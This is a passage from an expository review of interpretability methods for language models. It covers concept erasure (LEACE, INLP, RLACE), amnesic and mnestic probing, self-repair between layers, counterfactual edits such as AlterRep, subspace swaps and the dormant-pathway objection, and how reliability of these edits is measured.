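LEACE made collapsed lungs much harder for a linear probe to detect, particularly in patients who had a tube, yet probes could still detect the tube within each diagnosis group. TC-LEACE avoided most of the loss in detecting collapsed lungs, but probes could detect the tube about as well as after LEACE. Even the linear probe scored well above 0.5 on the tube after either method, partly because only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate the averages precisely. When He and colleagues computed the erasure on the test images themselves, the linear probe's scores for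 the tube in the two diagnosis groups were 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE depends on a strong correlation between the two attributes. Across 85 pairs of attributes in the face photographs, most of them weakly correlated, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

These experiments trained new probes on the edited vectors, so they do not show how a frozen model would respond. The two methods would also test different claims in amnesic probing. Erasing gender with LEACE removes some of the model's information about profession, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing either. TC-LEACE would test whether the model uses any information about gender beyond what can be inferred from profession.

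## What does a change in behaviour after erasure prove?

In amnesic probing, researchers conclude that a model uses a property if erasing it hurts the model's performance, and that the model does not use it if performance stays the same. Either conclusion can be wrong, even when no linear probe can find the property after the erasure. To avoid some of these errors, some researchers change a property's value instead of erasing it, for example by altering the representation of a singular subject so that the rest of the network processes it as plural, but this introduces other errors.

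### False positives

A false positive occurs when erasing a property changes the behaviour of a model that does not use it. This usually happens because the erasure also removes features the model needs, as when INLP harmed Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers.

Erasure can also cause a false positive by producing vectors unlike any that the model computes for real text. Suppose one number in a vector is +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, and a later layer squares it to detect whether the sentence has a subject. The square is 1 in both cases, so the difference between singular and plural does not affect the output. If the two are equally common, erasing the distinction sets the number to its average, 0. The square becomes 0, and the model behaves as if the sentence had no subject. Performance drops, although the model never used the erased distinction. Changing +1 to −1 would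 have left the square, and therefore the output, unchanged. The random-direction control would not reveal the problem, because erasing a random direction would hardly change this number.

### False negatives

A false negative occurs when erasure has no effect on a model that does use the property, and one cause is incomplete erasure. Canby and colleagues tested RLACE, a method that looks for the smallest set of directions whose removal stops linear probes from predicting the property. They used it to remove the subject's number (singular or plural) from BERT's last layer, and its completeness was only 0.30 at the most reliable setting. As with INLP, part of the shortfall may arise because the validation probes were not trained on vectors altered in this way.

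Even if linear probes fail completely, the representation may still encode the label nonlinearly. In the cipher example, LEACE changes nothing, so a later layer that multiplies the two numbers can still use the label.

The result also depends on which layer is edited. Later layers can recompute an erased property from the information that remains, as BERT's did with parts of speech. Or the model may have already used the property in an earlier layer, which is how Elazar and colleagues explain why erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no harm.

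### Later layers that compensate

Later layers can also restore the output without recomputing the property, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports this in language models. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another layer changed what it computed and made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so they had not learned it from having parts randomly disabled during training.

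*The Hydra Effect* uses a toy model to show why the absence of an effect is ambiguous. An input u produces an internal value x = u, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u),

where f is what a later component adds. Two quite different components guarantee that setting x to 0 has no effect on y. The first always subtracts x, so y is 0 for every input. The second adds nothing as long as x = u, but adds u if x has any other value.

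If u = 5, the output with the first component is 5 − 5 = 0 before the intervention and 0 − 0 = 0 after it. With the second component, the output is 5 + 0 = 5 before and 0 + 5 = 5 after. The intact second network gets its whole output from x, but removing x doesn't change that output. A researcher who only checks whether the output changes would treat the two networks alike.

Freezing the later component at its original value also fails to distinguish the two networks. If f stays fixed while x goes to 0, the output falls by 5 in both. This drop shows that x contributes directly to the output, but in the first network the later component normally cancels that contribution. To tell the networks apart, the researcher has to vary u and check whether the intact network's output changes with it.

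Layers partly cancel each other's contributions even in an undamaged model. In a transformer such as BERT or GPT-2, each layer adds a vector to a running total. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared these vectors across layers, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This is far from chance, since the cosine similarity between random vectors of 4,096 numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016. Layers further apart mostly added unrelated or mutually reinforcing vectors.

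If two neighbouring contributions are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Patrawala and colleagues also report that a layer cancels more when the layer before it has added more. Removing a contribution of size 1 would then also remove a correction of 0.2, so the running total would change by only 0.8. A small effect in an erasure test may therefore understate how much the layer supplied.

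The models learn this behaviour during training. OLMo 7B did not show it after 5% of its training but had begun to by 21%. The GPT-2 and Phi families never showed it, possibly because of how they use dropout. The experiments examined everything a layer adds rather than a particular property, and they did not include BERT, so they do not show that any amnesic probing result is wrong. But they do give another reason why a probe might find information that has little influence on the output, which is that the next layer may remove it.

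### A task where the right answer was known

Nobody knows in advance which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words, so the original experiments could not check whether amnesic probing gives correct results. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses a task in which two properties determine the answer. The model receives a sentence and a copy with one noun phrase replaced, and decides whether the second sentence follows from the first.

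One property is the lexical relation, which is whether the new phrase is more general than the one it replaces, more specific or unrelated. The other is the monotonicity of the context. In an upward context, a true sentence stays true when a phrase is replaced with a more general one, so "she saw a dog" implies "she saw an animal". In a downward context, a true sentence stays true when a phrase is replaced with a more specific one, so "she saw no animal" implies "she saw no dog".

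Rozanova and colleagues applied INLP to the final vector before the classifier head, which produces the model's answer. They erased each property alone, then both together, and finally the correct answer itself. The table shows accuracy before and after each erasure for the two best models, both versions of RoBERTa with further training.

| What they erased | Probe, model A | Task, model A | Probe, model B | Task, model B |
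|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical relation | 80.6% → 40.2% | 79.79% → 79.85% | 62.7% → 26.2% | 80.04% → 80.15% |
| Monotonicity | 87.7% → 41.4% | 79.79% → 79.70% | 89.8% → 46.5% | 80.19% → 80.19% |
| Both combined | 64.5% → 20.5% | 79.79% → 80.11% | 57.6% → 8.1% | 80.08% → 78.41% |
| The correct answer | 78.1% → 40.6% | 79.79% → 78.22% | 82.8% → 57.9% | 80.19% → 63.66% |

Erasure had a large effect only when it removed the answer from model B. By the usual reasoning, this would mean that neither model uses the two properties that determine the answer, and that model A hardly uses the answer itself. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that a lack of change does not prove that a model ignores a property. They suspect that INLP removes too few directions from such long vectors when a property has only two or three labels, and that the vectors store the same information several times.

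A simpler explanation for monotonicity is that the model uses it before the edited layer. By the last layer, the model may already have combined the two properties into an answer, which is all the head needs. If more general and more specific phrases are equally common, monotonicity alone does not help predict that answer, so erasing it can leave the answer intact.

That explanation fails for the last two rows. The combination of both properties determines the answer, so an edit that gives every combination the same average vector also prevents linear probes from recovering the answer. Redundant linear copies can't be the explanation either, because INLP continues until linear probes fail. Rozanova and colleagues rule out nonlinear copies because they say the classifier head is linear. But a linear head would itself be a linear probe, and in model A it would have to be right 78% of the time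 when a newly trained probe is right only 41% of the time. In the widely used Hugging Face implementation, RoBERTa's classifier head has a hidden layer with a nonlinear step. A nonlinear copy of the answer therefore seems the most likely explanation, although the experiment did not test for one.

A change in accuracy can also mislead. Among the weaker models, two versions of BERT gave the right answer only 46% and 51% of the time, and erasing the combination of both properties raised their accuracy by 13.7 and 7.5 points. The properties weren't necessarily harming them, since an edit can raise a poor model's accuracy just by making it give the most common answer more often.

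### Keeping only the probed directions

Rozanova and colleagues then turned the test round. Their "mnestic" probing gives the classifier head only the part of the vector that amnesic probing removes. If w₁ to w_k are the directions that INLP finds, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, this part is

Σ (wᵢ·h)wᵢ.

They added the directions one round at a time and recorded how fast the model's accuracy recovered. Accuracy rose steeply at once with the directions for the correct answer or for the combination of both properties, and almost as steeply with those for the lexical relation. Adding the directions for monotonicity did not help much more than adding random ones, which would make sense if the final vector no longer has to encode monotonicity separately.

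The random control for this test varied widely between draws. Three random directions matched the accuracy of the full vector in some draws but gave far lower accuracy in others. Many experiments use a single random draw, which could therefore support either conclusion.

Amnesic probing tests whether the directions are necessary, and mnestic probing tests whether they are sufficient. Mnestic probing can succeed where amnesic probing fails, because a copy of the information elsewhere in the vector doesn't affect the result. But its inputs are no more natural, since the head receives vectors with almost everything missing. Accuracy also rises eventually whichever directions the researcher adds. The chosen directions may hold correlated features too, so a steep rise does not prove that the property being tested is responsible.

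### Changing the value instead of deleting it

In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues studied how a recurrent language model tracks whether a subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. They trained probes to predict this from the model's internal states. For difficult sentences, they used a probe to correct those states as the model read, and the model's accuracy at choosing the verb form rose considerably.

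The correction follows the gradient of the probe's loss. For a linear probe with weights w that gives the correct label z (0 or 1) as a probability p of label 1, one step is

h + η(z − p)w,

where η is the step size. The edit moves the state along the probe's weight vector, and moves it less as the probe becomes more confident of the right label.

Collateral damage is a poor explanation for an improvement like this. A general preference for one verb form cannot explain it either, since the edit pushes some sentences towards singular and others towards plural. However, because the edit supplies the correct number, the improvement shows only that later steps respond to number in this form, which is slightly weaker than showing that they relied on it before the edit.

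Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) applied the same idea to sentence structure in *What if This Modified That?* They took sentences with two possible structures and edited the vectors of BERT-based models until a probe decoded one structure or the other. Some models changed their predictions accordingly, which suggests that these models use something like the distance between words in a sentence's syntax tree.

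This kind of edit can also give false negatives. Suppose a vector holds the same label twice, as (z, z), and the probe has learned to use the first number while the model uses the second. An edit along the probe's gradient changes only the first number, so the model's output stays the same. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found that language models do store syntactic information redundantly. They trained probes with dropout on the input vectors, which forces a probe to use all the copies it can find. Edits based on these probes revealed that models used syntax where earlier edits had shown no effect.

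Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced AlterRep, which builds on INLP, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction*. AlterRep keeps the part of the vector h that INLP would keep. For each direction w that INLP would delete, it puts back a component of size α|w·h|, with the sign that corresponds to the desired label. The researcher chooses the strength α.

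They used it to test whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose verb forms. In "the dogs that the farmer owns are tired", the verb "are" is outside the relative clause "that the farmer owns" and agrees with "dogs", while "owns" is inside it and agrees with "farmer". When they edited the vectors so that BERT treated a missing verb as inside or outside the clause, the verb forms it predicted shifted in the way English grammar predicts. The edits produced the particular errors that a mistaken clause boundary should cause, whereas deleting the information could at most have shown that BERT gets worse without it.

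### Swapping a component between two inputs

Researchers can also take the new value from another input. Let h be the vector for one sentence, h′ the vector for another, and v a direction of length 1. The swap replaces h with

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

The component along v then has a value that the model computed for a real sentence, and everything perpendicular to v stays the same. With several directions, the swap replaces the component in a subspace. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024) search for suitable subspaces by gradient descent and report finding structure that earlier methods missed. Canby and colleagues point out that such methods, unlike ordinary probing, generally need pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under study.

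In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised the serious objection that a swap can change the output by activating a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. In their example, a small network turns an input x into the vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output is therefore always x and comes entirely from the third number. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always 0.

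If we replace the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 for an input of 1 with the component for an input of 5, the vector (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The third number, which normally carries x to the output, has not changed. The first number determined how far the swap moved the vector, and the output changed because the swap also moved the second number, which affects the output but never varies in normal use. A researcher would naturally but wrongly conclude that this direction carries x to the output.

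Makelov and colleagues also found examples in real language models, both when the models recalled facts and when they worked out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They also presented a case where earlier analysis of the model supported the result of a subspace swap, and they did not reject the method altogether.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because their definition also covers explanations most people would accept as correct. They attribute the illusions in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their swaps. The disagreement is partly about what to call an illusion, and it does not affect the toy example, where a swap works perfectly but points to the wrong pathway.

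Swapping each number separately can distinguish the two cases in that example. Swapping only the first gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Swapping only the second changes nothing, since it is 0 for both inputs. If neither part has an effect without the other, the researcher should suspect a dormant pathway. In a larger model, the corresponding check is whether the part of the direction that affects the output also varies with the property on ordinary inputs.

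### How precise are these edits?

Canby and colleagues tested INLP and five other methods on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". Each method had to delete or change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and preserve that of the other noun ("keys"). The researchers removed the correlation between the two nouns' numbers from the validation probes' training data, because a probe for one noun might otherwise have relied partly on the other.

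Completeness needs a different target when an edit changes a value instead of deleting it. The validation probe should then be certain of the new label, so

completeness = 1 − δ(probe's output, certainty about the new label).

If an edit should make the subject plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. Intervention selectivity and reliability are calculated the same way for both kinds of edit.

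The table gives the scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. The first three methods come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier fail. They train an MLP probe and follow its gradient to move the vector towards the other label, changing each number in the vector by at most a set amount.

| Method | Probe | Edit | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
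|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MLP | Change | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | MLP | Change | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | MLP | Change | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | Linear | Change | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | Linear | Delete | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear | Delete | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Each method has an adjustable strength, and with all of them a stronger edit changed the target property more completely but, beyond a certain point, also disturbed the other noun's number. Canby and colleagues call this trade-off inherent, though their evidence is only that six methods showed it. The selectivity scores also cover only one other property, so a score of 0.78 doesn't show how the edit affected the rest of the vector.

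AlterRep and INLP use the same probes here, but AlterRep's reliability is 0.83 and INLP's is 0.46. Changing the value evidently scores much better than deleting it, though part of the gap may again come from the validation probes.

Across BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of the Pythia language model, Canby and colleagues conclude that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones. The exception is in BERT's upper layers. The three gradient methods, which are nonlinear, were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, but the linear method AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. This is plausible because the output layer can use grammatical number most easily if it is already in a linear form, while vectors in earlier layers still pass through many nonlinear steps. Where a linear edit is enough, a more flexible one mainly adds collateral damage. But all the nonlinear methods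 change the property, while two of the three linear ones delete it, so only the comparison with AlterRep, which also changes it, isolates the effect of linearity.

### Does a more reliable edit have a larger effect?

BERT chose the right verb form 98.62% of the time before any edit. Canby and colleagues measured how much each edit of the last layer lowered this accuracy. More complete and more reliable edits generally had larger effects, which they take as a sign that reliable methods give stronger and more consistent results. At most settings, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong form almost every time.

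However, the comparison favours edits that change the value, because they would have a larger effect than deletions even if both worked perfectly. A perfect deletion would reduce BERT to chance between two verb forms, lowering its accuracy by about 49 points, while a perfect change from singular to plural would make it wrong every time, lowering its accuracy by almost 99.

The gradient methods also show that an imprecise edit can have a large effect. They could reduce BERT's accuracy as much as AlterRep did, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they changed the target property almost completely and disturbed the other property more. The size of the effect mostly depended on how completely the edit changed the target. A researcher who chooses the edit with the largest effect on behaviour may be choosing the one that disturbs other properties most.

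Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, object that a probe's boundary between labels may not match the one the model uses. Their method, HDMI, needs no probe to make the edit. It changes the vector to raise the model's score for one word, such as "are", and lower its score for another, such as "is". In the last layer, each score is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, so the best direction is the difference between the two words' weights,

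d = w_are − w_is.

A step of length ε in this direction widens the gap between the scores by ε‖d‖, the most any step of that length can. Raising the score for "are" alone can fail, because "is" has similar weights and its score may rise even faster. Khorasani and colleagues report that their method is more reliable than earlier ones on two sets of grammatical tests, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a small Pythia model.

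This is a sensible way to control a model's output, but it is a circular test of what the model uses, because the edit changes the output from "is" to "are" whether or not the model normally bases that choice on the subject's grammatical number. The only open question is whether the edit also changes the grammatical number that a validation probe predicts. In the last layer, even that change may only mean that the probe and the output layer have similar weights.
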